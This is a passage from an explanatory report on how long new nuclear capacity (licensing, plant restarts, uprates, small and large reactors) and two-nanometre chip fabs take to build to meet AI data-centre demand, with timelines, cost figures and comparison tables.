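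Even these savings assume that nothing else could have held up the start of construction. While the NRC reviews an application, the owner can finish the design, order parts, prepare the site and raise money. If the review takes *R* years and this other work takes *W*, the wait before first concrete is

$$B = \max(R, W)$$

Suppose the other work takes three years. Cutting the review from four years to one and a half then saves only one year, because the owner still isn't ready. Vogtle's builders poured their first concrete 13 months after they got the licence, and their design was unfinished even then. A faster licence might have let them start with worse drawings. (The owners and builders did argue over the cost of late approvals, so the wait was not free.)

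Long Mott is in much the same position. Dow has its permit but still has to complete more engineering and get its board's approval. It expects to consider only a preliminary investment decision in 2027, according to Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit*. At Kemmerer, TerraPower began work on the non-nuclear buildings in June 2024, 21 months before the permit. The NRC finished its review early, but the plant is three years behind the Energy Department's original target. TerraPower blamed at least two years of that delay on fuel, which it had planned to buy from Russia.

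X-energy told POWER that the NRC "is not the impediment" some people think it is. Dow's timetable supports the remark, though X-energy has good reason to be polite about its regulator because it has another licence to apply for.

Reformers have a better argument about regulation after the permit is issued. Inspections, quality rules and paperwork continue throughout construction, and they account for much of the growth in American reactor costs. In Forsyth and colleagues' model, the regulator causes only about three months of delay, but that is probably too low, because even the model's well-run plant has to meet every rule. Trump's limit on design changes during construction would have helped less at Vogtle, where the builders made most of the changes.

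Licensing could matter more for small reactors. If a factory can eventually deliver one that takes two years to install, an 18-month review becomes a large part of the total time, and a second review for the operating licence could leave a finished reactor idle. The NRC has therefore proposed a separate, faster track for the smallest designs. Breakthrough Journal's *The New Nuclear Story* (2026) mentions another obstacle, the emergency planning zone that extends ten miles around existing plants. A reactor the size of a shipping container wouldn't need nearly that much, and the NRC already accepts that smaller reactors can have smaller zones.

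But small reactors are also the least proven. The Business Times' *AI’s nuclear power push runs into cost and regulatory hurdles* reports that American nuclear start-ups had raised $4.6 billion so far in 2026, but that banks were holding back until they saw the technology working. A faster licence helps to reassure the banks only if somebody then builds the reactor.

### What speed could cost

Critics of the reforms worry that the NRC will be less independent and less careful. Trump's order requires the NRC to weigh economic and security benefits alongside safety, and to rewrite its rules with White House officials. When he signed it, the White House said the order would not remove any of the five commissioners. Three weeks later he dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson.

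The NRC is also losing experienced staff while its workload grows. The White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more posts, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the people leaving were the most senior and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. Losing that experience could defeat the purpose of the deadlines, since a reviewer who has never seen a sodium-cooled reactor will either take longer or miss problems.

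Another reform narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts who comment on safety reviews. From February 2027 they would concentrate on new or noteworthy safety questions and lose their right to demand an answer when they propose a new rule. The NRC expects this to save less than $400,000 a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). That is a very small saving for narrowing the independent review of plants that cost billions, though the committee's chairman supports the change.

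There is no evidence so far that the faster reviews have missed a serious fault, but there could hardly be any, because neither Kemmerer nor Long Mott has operated. The critics' best reason for caution is that an accident can delay other reactors. Europe's median construction time rose by almost six years after Chernobyl, more than twice the time an 18-month review would have saved at Vogtle. Chernobyl was not the only cause of that increase, but even people who care only about speed have reason to want a regulator the public trusts.

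### Waste, state laws and opponents

A state can refuse a reactor that the NRC has approved. A 1976 California law bans new reactors until the federal government approves a way to dispose of their waste permanently, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban in 1983. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, and Illinois has exempted small reactors from its ban since 2024. An AI company can avoid a state's ban by putting its data centre in another state.

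The United States has no permanent site for used nuclear fuel. Congress promised in 1982 that the government would start collecting it by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the burial site, but the state fought the plan for decades and the Obama administration abandoned it. Plants keep their used fuel in pools and in steel and concrete casks, which is safe enough for now and doesn't physically prevent anyone from building a reactor.

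The lack of a permanent site for nuclear waste has delayed reactor licences. In 2012 a federal court ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not properly studied what would happen if no such site ever opened. The NRC then stopped issuing final reactor licences for two years while it did the study. This is good evidence for the reformers' complaint about environmental litigation, because one lawsuit held up every applicant at once. Courts have since become more deferential. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to give agencies wide discretion over environmental reviews, and a federal appeals court applied that ruling in the NRC's favour in July 2026.

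Local opponents can stop even a finished plant. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost about $6 billion, and the NRC gave it a full operating licence in 1989. It never sold any power, because the county decided that residents could not evacuate the island in time and the state agreed with the owner to close it. Developers now look for communities that want a reactor. The Kemmerer reactor is replacing a coal plant, and coal towns often have a grid connection, cooling water and workers who need new jobs.

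A change of government could also undo the reforms. A new president can cancel an executive order in a day. Final rules last longer because the NRC must follow a formal process to change them, but that process may be fairly short. The rule on test data went from proposal to final version in under seven months. An owner whose reactor takes 12 years will see three presidential elections before it opens, and cannot know which rules will be in force when it applies for its operating licence.

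### Britain's attempt

British regulators draw similar complaints. A new reactor design usually goes through a Generic Design Assessment before it is built there, which has typically taken four to five years. TerraPower's Natrium entered the process in early 2026. The developer also needs a nuclear site licence, planning consent and environmental permits from several authorities.

In November 2025 a government taskforce under the economist John Fingleton called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants. It recommended having a single commission take the final decisions and spending less on precautions against very small risks. British law requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and the taskforce thought regulators often took this too far, a complaint American reformers also make about ALARA. Its best-known example was the £700 million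 to be spent on protecting fish at Hinkley Point C, though this is less than 3 per cent of the plant's cost.

The British approach gives one authority the power to settle disagreements, whereas the American order relies on deadlines and fees. Either might have saved some time at Hinkley Point, but neither would have shortened the longest wait before construction. The French developer, EDF, had a site licence by November 2012 and planning consent by March 2013. It poured the first concrete for the reactor in December 2018, after years of negotiating the price of the electricity and raising the money.

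## When nuclear power ordered for AI is due to arrive

Despite these waits, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have signed contracts for nuclear power. Some buy the output of plants that are already running, and others pay for upgrades, restarts of closed plants or new reactors. Power from a running plant may be available within months, while a new reactor may not open until well into the 2030s. Companies often announce a single total that combines power from running plants and new reactors.

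### Running plants and upgrades

In October 2026 Google agreed to buy 2,700 MW for 15 years from reactors that Constellation already runs, according to The Vanguard USA's *Google backs 890 MW nuclear uprates, DOE offers Vistra $4.2B*. This purchase adds nothing to the supply, so if total demand grows, someone still has to build another power plant. In a separate 20-year contract, Google will buy 890 MW that Constellation expects to gain by upgrading 11 reactors.

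An upgrade, or "uprate", gets more electricity out of an existing reactor, where the site, containment and trained staff are already in place. Engineers can fit a better turbine, which turns more of the heat into electricity, or the owner can ask the NRC to let it run the reactor at higher power. Constellation plans to spend more than $4.3 billion on Google's 890 MW, or about $4,800 per kilowatt, which is less than half the overnight cost of the new reactors at Vogtle.

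| Buyer | Plants | Existing output | Added by upgrades | When the upgrades are due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Constellation plants on the PJM grid | 2,700 MW | 890 MW | 2028 to 2032 |
| Amazon | Calvert Cliffs, Maryland | 500 MW | 190 MW | 2030 to 2032 |
| Meta | Three Vistra plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania | About 2,200 MW | 433 MW | Mostly after 2030 |
| Meta | Clinton, Illinois | About 1,100 MW | 30 MW | No firm date |

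(Amazon's existing output is the 690 MW in its contract, as Asianet Newsable's *Constellation Energy Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook After Q3 Beat* reports it, minus the upgrade.)

The entries in the table total about 6.5 GW of existing output and 1.5 GW of upgrades. Contracts for existing output can still help the grid if they keep an old plant open. The Energy Department says the work at Vistra's plants would support another 20 years of operation after their current licences expire.

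The purchase contracts are firmer than the plans for the upgrades. The NRC expects Vistra's main applications between 2029 and 2032, so little of Vistra's 433 MW can arrive by 2030. The federal government has conditionally offered loans of up to $4.2 billion to Vistra and up to $5 billion to Constellation. Constellation says the loan offer is not a final decision to go ahead with any particular upgrade.

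The government wants 5 GW of upgrades by 2029, more than three times what these buyers have backed. Some of the larger upgrades may have to wait for uranium fuel enriched to between 5 and 8 per cent, which should allow bigger upgrades than the usual fuel, enriched to 3 to 5 per cent. Westinghouse is building a factory to make it, but The Vanguard USA's *Westinghouse invests $1 billion in LEU+ fuel plant* reports that the factory will not open until 2030.

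### Restarting three closed plants

| Plant | Capacity | Buyer | First target | Latest target | Progress by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 805 MW | Two rural cooperatives | Late 2025 | Contract deadline of 1 March 2027 | Fuel loaded, reactor not yet started |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 MW | Microsoft, for 20 years | 2028 | End of 2027 | Environmental review finished |
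| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 MW | Google, over 90 per cent | Early 2029 | Early 2029 | NRC decisions due by January 2028 |

Palisades is the closest to producing power, although none of its output is going to an AI company, according to WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). Its owner, Holtec, took over the plant in 2022 to dismantle it, then decided to restart it. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 tubes of the steam generators, where hot water from the reactor makes the steam that drives the turbine. In September 2026, a bundle of fuel rods tipped 30 degrees inside the reactor. Holtec had to build a special machine to remove it and get the NRC's approval, and did not finish until 21 October, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026).

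A week later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the plant would start "in a few weeks" (WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026)). At the end of November, World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that the reactor was fully fuelled, but Holtec still had to test the safety systems, heat the coolant and start the chain reaction. A restart avoids years of pouring concrete, but the owner may not know what needs repair until workers open the old equipment.

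Crane is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, next to the one that partly melted in 1979. It closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Constellation first promised to reopen it in 2028 and later brought the date forward to 2027, but the grid may not be ready. Kearney reports in *Constellation affirme que des projets de transmission retardés empêchent le redémarrage rapide* that the grid operator, PJM, wanted many new lines finished, including hundreds of kilometres of high-voltage line, before it could count on Crane's full output. Some will not be ready until December 2030.

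In June 2026 federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of grid rights to Crane from an old power station near Philadelphia, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026). The transfer could save about three years, far more than the NRC's faster review saved at Kemmerer. The old station, which burns oil and gas, is due to close, so the grid's supply will grow by much less than Crane's 835 MW.

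Neil Chatterjee, a former member of the same federal energy commission, wrote in early 2026 that restarting a closed plant "will never work". The National's *Not so fast* (2026) cites his concern that Crane's reactor vessel may have become brittle. Palisades has since got further than his prediction suggests, but it has not restarted yet.

A storm damaged Duane Arnold's cooling towers in 2020, shortly before the plant was due to close. Iowa Public Radio's *What restarting the Duane Arnold power plant tells us about nuclear energy* (2026) reports that Google paid the initial costs of the owner's application to the NRC. A federal loan of up to $1.9 billion in September 2026 completed the financing.

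Restarting a closed reactor looks cheap. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts the cost of restarting Crane at $1.6 billion, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, not much more than a new gas plant. But few other closed American reactors are intact enough to restart, so this source of new power will soon run out.

### Contracts for new small reactors

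In January 2026 Meta announced nuclear agreements for up to 6.6 GW by 2035. About 2.2 GW of this is existing output from Vistra's plants, and 0.4 GW is to come from upgrades by Vistra. The other 4 GW depends on reactors from TerraPower and Oklo, neither of which has finished a commercial plant.

The dates below are the ones the companies announced with these deals:

| Buyer | Developer | Capacity | Announced dates | Commitment |
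|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | TerraPower, up to eight plants | 2,760 MW | First two from 2032, all by 2035 | Money for two plants, rights to power from six more |
| Meta | Oklo, in southern Ohio | 1,200 MW | First phase in 2030, all by 2034 | Meta can pay for power in advance |
| Google | Kairos Power, starting in Tennessee | Up to 500 MW | First plant in 2030, all by 2035 | A framework, with contracts to follow for each plant |
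| Amazon | X-energy, at the Cascade site in Washington State | 320 MW, possibly 960 MW later | Early 2030s | Money for early studies, and a right to buy the first 320 MW |

TerraPower's first plant, at Kemmerer in Wyoming, shows how such dates can slip. It is a federal demonstration project, not part of Meta's order, and the Energy Department originally wanted it running by about 2027. TerraPower (2026) now expects to complete it in 2030, while Bleizeffer (2026), in *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project*, says it will enter service in 2031.

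In September 2026 the lead contractor, Bechtel, left after failing to agree terms for the next phase. TerraPower said this would not affect the schedule, but by late November it had not announced a replacement, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Kemmerer Faces Worker Housing Crunch Amid Questions Over TerraPower Contractor* (2026). The project will need more than 1,600 workers in a town of about 2,400 people. Bechtel had been collecting proposals to house them, and nobody knows whether its successor will use those proposals.

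The plant's $4 billion price comes to $11,600 per kilowatt, slightly more than Vogtle's overnight cost. The comparison is a little unfair to the plant, because its tank of hot molten salt stores energy that can raise output from 345 to 500 MW when demand peaks. TerraPower has chosen the South Korean builder Hyundai Engineering & Construction for up to eight later plants, and Hyundai is to guarantee their price and completion date. Westinghouse's bankruptcy showed that such a guarantee protects the buyer only while the builder can afford to honour it.

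### Is any American reactor under construction?

Sources use different dates for the start of construction on TerraPower's reactor. The company broke ground in June 2024 and announced the "official start of construction" in April 2026, after it received its permit. By either date, the United States has a commercial power reactor under construction.

Most international comparisons follow the IAEA, which counts a reactor as under construction only once workers have begun pouring its base slab. Bechtel told World Nuclear News in *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) that it had begun "foundational work" on TerraPower's Kemmerer plant, and visitors in October saw excavation at the reactor site. Unless TerraPower has started pouring the slab since then, Kemmerer does not count as under construction. Kairos has poured concrete for a test reactor in Tennessee, but lists of power reactors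 leave it out because it will not generate electricity.

If TerraPower pours the first concrete at Kemmerer early in 2027 and opens the plant by the end of 2030, construction will take less than four years, counted from that pour. Builders have rarely been that quick. Japanese companies managed it with several reactors begun in the 1990s, but they had plenty of recent practice. Kemmerer is smaller than those reactors, which may help, but it is also the first of its kind.

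### What the new designs still need

TerraPower, Oklo, Kairos and X-energy all need HALEU, a fuel in which 5 to 20 per cent of the uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits most easily. When TerraPower chose its design, only Russia sold HALEU commercially. American production has begun but is still small. Companies that enrich uranium want firm orders before they expand, but developers find it hard to sell reactors without a secure fuel supply.

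Even ordinary fuel depends partly on Russia, which supplied nearly 26 per cent of the enriched uranium for American reactors in 2025, according to WMUK. The United States has banned these imports, but buyers can get exemptions until the end of 2027. Westinghouse's AP1000 uses ordinary fuel, as does the small reactor that the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, plans at Clinch River. Neither reactor needs HALEU, but both will compete for the enrichment capacity that replaces Russia's.

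Large water-cooled reactors also need very heavy steel parts. The pressure vessel of an AP1000 weighs 360 tonnes, and only a few factories have presses and furnaces big enough to make its main sections. Buyers often have to order these parts, along with turbines and generators, many years before builders need them (World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026)). TerraPower's vessel can have thinner walls because its liquid sodium coolant does not have to be under high pressure.

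Small reactors are supposed to become cheap once factories make them in large numbers. No American factory mass-produces them yet, and a manufacturer is unlikely to build such a factory for two or three orders. TerraPower chose 12 equipment suppliers for its Kemmerer plant only in August 2026. The first few plants will therefore involve much of the custom work that makes large reactors slow to build.

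Finally, none of the four companies operates a commercial plant that would show buyers how its design performs. China runs a helium-cooled reactor similar to X-energy's, and Russia runs sodium-cooled ones, so the basic ideas work. Oklo's test reactor in Texas achieved a chain reaction in August 2026, less than a year after ground-breaking, but The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo’s Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations* (2026) describes it as a reactor for research and training. Oklo can use it to test parts for its planned power plant, but not to find out how often that plant will break down or what its electricity will cost.

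A permit does not mean construction is about to start. T&D World's *TVA Receives Construction Permit for Clinch River BWRX-300 Advanced Nuclear Reactor* reports that TVA has its permit but has not announced a construction date.

### The federal plan for ten large reactors

The Trump administration wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. In June 2026 the Energy Department offered $17.5 billion in conditional loans to order the parts that take longest to make for up to ten AP1000 reactors, two at each of five sites. For each pair, Westinghouse and a power company must first put in $1 billion of their own money. Seven companies have signed letters of intent, which do not oblige them to build anything, and the department would not name them.

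In October, the United States and South Korea outlined a $120 billion framework for six AP1000s and two South Korean APR1400s, the model used in the United Arab Emirates. World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reports that these eight would count towards the same ten rather than add to them. The sites, schedules and commercial terms are undecided. South Korea is to pay $10 billion in advance by the end of 2026, mainly for parts that take a long time to make.

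The framework allows $100 billion for construction and $20 billion in reserve. The eight reactors would produce about 9.4 GW, so the construction budget is about $10,600 per kilowatt, close to Vogtle's $11,000. Spangler and colleagues expected the cost to fall to $6,200 by the fourth plant, but the two governments do not seem to be relying on that.

Officials said the reactors could start construction by 2030 and operate in the mid-2030s (McDermott and Daly, 2026, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*). That would require building them in about five years. Spangler and colleagues' optimistic forecast for the next American AP1000 plant is seven years, which would mean opening in 2037. At Vogtle's pace, it would open in 2040. Ordering parts early could save up to three years, according to Westinghouse, but much of that saving would come before the first concrete is poured.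 The builders have one advantage over Vogtle's, because the NRC has approved an updated AP1000 design that includes the changes made at Vogtle.

### How much new power by 2030 and 2035

The table below leaves out existing output that AI companies have bought. It includes new plants for other customers, such as Palisades and Long Mott, because they also add to supply.

| | End of 2030, if all goes to plan | End of 2035, if all goes to plan | End of 2035, cautious estimate |
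|---|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Upgrades | 0.5 GW | 1.5 GW | 1.5 GW |
| New small reactors | 0.5 GW | 6.4 GW | 1.0 GW |
| New large reactors | None | 11 GW | None |
| Total | 3.3 GW | 21.2 GW | 4.8 GW |

The estimate for 2030 assumes that Constellation has finished half of Google's upgrades and that Kemmerer and the first units from Kairos and Oklo are running. The cautious estimate for 2035 includes only the small commercial plants that already have a construction permit (Kemmerer, Clinch River and Long Mott) and assumes no large reactor opens by then.

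AI data centres in the United States could need 50 to 100 GW by 2030. All the new nuclear capacity due by then would cover 3 to 7 per cent of that, and only about 2 GW of the new capacity is for AI companies. Even if demand stopped growing in 2030 at 100 GW, by 2035 the full programme would cover about a fifth of it and the cautious version about a twentieth.

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, expects small reactors to reach wide commercial use only around 2035. This fits the cautious estimate better than the developers' schedules, which show more than 6 GW of small reactors running by then. The plan for large reactors affects the total even more, and it has no confirmed sites or firm orders.

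### Why AI companies sign anyway

A contract for future nuclear power can cost the buyer little at first, because under a normal power purchase agreement the buyer pays only for the electricity the plant delivers. If a reactor opens five years late, the developer and its lenders bear most of the loss, while the buyer keeps running its gas turbines. Google at Duane Arnold and Meta with TerraPower have paid some money early, but far less than a plant costs.

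Data centres will need power for much longer than their first chips last. A site that opens with gas generators in 2028 could switch to a reactor in the late 2030s, which would cut its carbon emissions and protect its owner from rising gas prices. Developers can build only a few reactors at first, so a company that signs a contract early may also get its reactor before its competitors do.

Local politics is another reason. PJM has proposed that large users bring their own power, and Google says its deal with Constellation lets it grow "without passing on costs to residential customers". But Iowa Public Radio's *U.S. Department of Energy loans $1.9 billion to help restart Duane Arnold* (2026) reports fears among people near the plant that Google's planned data centre will raise local bills or get priority in a blackout.

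The projects need these contracts more than the buyers do, because lenders want to know who will pay for the electricity. Constellation says its deals with Google and Amazon led it to invest more than $7 billion in upgrades. The Nuclear Company, a start-up, has proposed six AP1000s in Kentucky, which would be the largest nuclear plant in the country. The Vanguard USA's *The Nuclear Company proposes six-AP1000 Kentucky campus* (2026) reports that the company hopes to have its federal approvals by 2028, but so far it has no buyer, financing or application before the NRC.

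## How long a two-nanometre chip factory takes

A new fab usually opens sooner than a new reactor, but estimates of how long it takes also depend on what they count. In April 2026 C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, told investors that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Three months later he said five to seven years (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). The two estimates are consistent, because the longer one includes developing a new manufacturing process. TSMC does this once for each node and can then use the process in as many fabs as it likes.

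### The order of the work

A chip maker first needs a large site with little vibration and reliable supplies of water and power. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a CSET policy brief, cites an estimate that a modern fab uses about five million gallons (19 million litres) of water a day. An advanced fab can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, roughly 60 MW.

TSMC then builds in three phases, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). Builders first put up the shell, which consists of the foundations, steel frame and outer walls. Next, they install the cleanroom, power supply and pipes inside it. Finally, they connect the chip-making machines, or tools. A typical plant has a cleanroom of 40,000 square metres and 2,000 tools, each with about 50 connections, according to Exyte, a company that builds fabs, in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs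 twice as much*. Fitters therefore have about 100,000 connections to make.

Next, engineers transfer the process from a fab where it already works. They copy the settings for more than a thousand steps and adjust the new tools until the results match. A trial wafer takes months to pass through the steps, and a mistake in an early one may not show up until the end. Engineers therefore start new batches continually and test wafers at intermediate stages. During qualification, customers check that their own chips work and last long enough. Volume production can then begin.

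The timetable below counts months from the start of design. The dates for permits and construction come from Exyte, and the start of production is based on CSET's averages for fabs of the 2010s. The ramp lasts 18 months, the middle of Wei's range. The other dates are rough estimates.

| Work | Taiwan, months | United States, months |
|---|---|---|
| Design, permits and utility connections | 0–13 | 0–20 |
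| Shell | 6–13 | 14–26 |
| Cleanroom, power and pipes | 9–19 | 19–38 |
| Tool delivery and installation | 16–25 | 33–42 |
| Process transfer and trial wafers | 19–27 | 37–44 |
| Customer qualification | 22–27 | 40–44 |
| Ramp in yield and volume | 27–45 | 44–62 |

Almost every task overlaps with the next. If each had to wait for the one before to finish, the Taiwanese fab would start production after 52 months instead of 27. Builders can fit out one end of the cleanroom while others are still working on the roof at the far end. But they can't install a tool until the air around it is clean, and the fab can't take a wafer through the whole process until it has at least one working tool of every kind.

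### What the construction records show

VerWey studied 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was the fastest region at 584 days and Southeast Asia the slowest at 781. The American average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642. The American average for the 2010s covers only 22 fabs, so a few troubled projects could have raised it considerably.

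These figures exclude the time spent getting permits. They also exclude extensions to existing sites, which TSMC and Samsung often use to add capacity. They cover only fabs that had started production by December 2020, so they omit the slowest projects of the last few years, as Ritchie's reactor data does. This omission should matter less for fabs than for reactors, because most fabs take only about two years.

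A more serious limitation is that none of the 635 fabs made two-nanometre chips, and many made much simpler ones. A fab's size, though, seems to make little difference to how long it takes to build. Taiwan's largest fabs, which can start 100,000 or more wafers a month, took an average of 731 days to build, compared with 654 for all its fabs, and China's largest were built faster than its average.

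Exyte's estimates are newer and include the months before construction. The last column converts VerWey's figures into months for comparison.

| Region | Before construction (Exyte) | Construction (Exyte) | Total (Exyte) | Start of construction to production (VerWey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 6 | 13 | 19 | 21, in the 2010s |
| Southeast Asia | 7 | 16 | 23 | 26, since 1990 |
| Europe | 10 | 24 | 34 | 23, since 1990, with the Middle East |
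| United States | 14 | 24 | 38 | 30, in the 2010s |

Exyte's totals probably end when the building is ready, not when it makes chips. In three of the four regions, the fabs VerWey studied took six to ten months longer to reach production than Exyte allows for construction, which is about the time needed to install tools and run trial wafers. Europe is the exception, perhaps because its average includes many small fabs from the 1990s.

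An American fab takes 19 months longer than a Taiwanese one, by Exyte's count. Eight of the extra months come before construction starts and 11 come during it, so quicker permits alone would close less than half the gap. Taiwanese crews build around the clock. A leading-edge fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work, or about 9,000 people working full-time for 24 months. Doing the same work in 13 months would take about 16,000 people.

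TSMC's latest Taiwanese projects look even faster. In October 2026, Wei announced another three-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production to start in the first half of 2028, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. That is 15 to 20 months after the announcement, less than his own rule of two to three years. TSMC may well have started preparing before it told investors, so the announcement date is a poor guide to when it decided to build. TSMC is also adding three-nanometre capacity without a new building, by converting five-nanometre tools in Tainan.

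### What the new process adds

Two-nanometre transistors are harder to make because of their wrap-around gate. Machines first grow alternating thin layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then cut the stack into narrow ridges. A chemical removes the silicon-germanium, leaving a few silicon sheets suspended one above another like shelves. Other machines coat each sheet with an extremely thin insulator and fill the gaps with metal to make the gate. The previous design used a solid ridge, so it didn't need the removal step.

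The extra steps need more tools and space, and each step is another chance to spoil the wafer. Smaller features also make a chip vulnerable to smaller particles, so the cleanroom air, water and gases have to be purer.

A company can make one good transistor years before it can make a good chip. Engineers usually test a new process on a type of memory called SRAM, which processors use to keep data close at hand. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors, and a large block repeats the cell so many times that even rare faults show up. A 256-megabit test chip has about 1.6 billion transistors in its cells. If each fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the share of chips with no faults is

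$$Y = (1-p)^{1{,}600{,}000{,}000}$$

With one failure per billion transistors, only 20 per cent of the chips are perfect. To get 90 per cent, the failure rate has to fall to about one in 15 billion. (Real memory chips include spare cells that can replace a few faulty ones, so the requirement is slightly less strict.)

In July 2026 TSMC reported a yield of nearly 90 per cent on 256-megabit test chips made with A14, the successor to its two-nanometre process. It plans to start "risk production" in 2027 and volume production in 2028. In risk production, customers accept wafers before the process is fully proven.

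Its two-nanometre process, N2, went through the same stages:

| Date | Progress of N2 |
|---|---|
| 2019 | TSMC begins research and development |
| June 2022 | It presents the process to customers, with production planned for 2025 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Volume production begins in Taiwan |
| Second quarter of 2026 | N2 provides 3 per cent of wafer revenue |
| Third quarter of 2026 | N2 provides 8 per cent |
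| 2027 | Planned capacity is more than double that of 2026 |

N2 therefore took six to seven years from the start of research to volume production, and it met the schedule set in 2022. TSMC began building the fabs before the research was finished, so construction added little to the total. Production has ramped up steeply since then. The third-quarter figure comes from Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Because TSMC's total sales also grew, its revenue from N2 roughly tripled in three months.

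TSMC starts each new node in Taiwan so that the fab can work closely with the company's researchers. Fabs abroad get the process later, when most of the early problems are solved.

### TSMC's fabs in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020. Construction was to start in 2021 and finish by 2024, according to TIME's *Taiwanese Chipmaker Plans to Build $12 Billion Factory in Arizona* (2020). In 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025, but the fab met the original date by starting volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024.

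This fab took four and a half years from its announcement, and construction took about three and a half. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US* says it took around five years from ground-breaking, which cannot be right because TSMC broke ground in 2021.

| Arizona fab | Start of construction | Tools move in | Volume production | First target for production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
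| First, four-nanometre | April 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2024 |
| Second, three-nanometre | By December 2022 | October 2026 | Due in the third quarter of 2027 | 2026 |
| Third, two-nanometre | Mid-2025 | Due in September 2027 | Perhaps 2028 or 2029 | Before 2030 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July 2026 | No date | No date | No date |

The dates for the third and fourth fabs come mainly from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) and the Arizona Technology Council, which reports the ground-breaking in mid-2025. The planned date for starting tool installation in the second fab comes from Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026).

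The second fab, which TSMC often describes as ahead of schedule, is ahead of a revised target of 2028 but behind the original target of 2026, which TSMC set when it announced the fab in December 2022. In January 2026 TSMC moved production forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027, as Focus Taiwan reported, and in October it specified the third quarter.

The second fab will have taken about four years and eight months from the start of construction, over a year longer than the first. Most of that time passed before the tools arrived. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that the building was complete, according to a transcript on SemiWiki, but tools were not due until nine months later. The time it took to put up the building therefore does not explain the whole delay. A finished building may still lack parts of its cleanroom, and TSMC may also have chosen to send scarce tools elsewhere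 first.

The improvement is clearer in the stage after tools arrive, which took about two years at the first fab and should take nine to 11 months at the second. The second fab can reuse the first one's suppliers, training and methods. Hartware reports that TSMC has cut the time to build a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. That must cover only part of the work, because the same article says the first Arizona fab took up to three years to construct.

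If the third fab also needs nine to 11 months after its tools arrive, it will start volume production in mid-2028. If it needs two years, as the first did, production will begin in the second half of 2029. Two-nanometre chips will then have been in production in Taiwan for nearly three to four years. The later date matches Tom's Hardware's forecast of trial production in 2028 and volume production in 2029. Both dates meet the original target of making two-nanometre chips before the end of the decade, reported in SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*.

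A fab does not reach full output as soon as volume production starts. Chen describes the first fab as "ramping production" in July 2026, more than a year and a half after volume production began. TSMC needed four years to get operations under control at WaferTech, a fab it decided in 1996 to build in Washington State.

A high yield on phone chips is weak evidence that a new fab is ready to make large AI processors. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said that the first Arizona fab's yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues point out that Arizona was using a process that had been in volume production in Taiwan for over two years. It was also making mostly small chips, of about one square centimetre, while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia processors of nearly eight square centimetres. With one fatal defect in every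 ten square centimetres, about 90 per cent of the small chips would work but only 45 per cent of the large ones.

In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, bringing the total to $265 billion, and Wei said this would probably pay for at least four more chip and packaging plants. He gave no opening dates because the schedule will depend on demand. Hartware reports that about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for two-nanometre and newer chips could be in the United States by 2030. Only one two-nanometre fab is under construction there, so TSMC would have to finish several more quickly to reach that share, and the long ramp makes this harder.

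### Intel, Samsung and Rapidus

Other companies have two-nanometre projects too. Intel's version is called 18A.

| Project | Announced | First target | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, Arizona | March 2021 | 2024 | Volume production began in October 2025 |
| Intel, Ohio | January 2022 | 2025 | 2030 or 2031, as Intel said in February 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | November 2021 | Second half of 2024 | 2026, as the US government said in April 2024 |
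| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2022 | 2027 | October 2027 to March 2028 for standard chips, April 2028 or later for AI chips |

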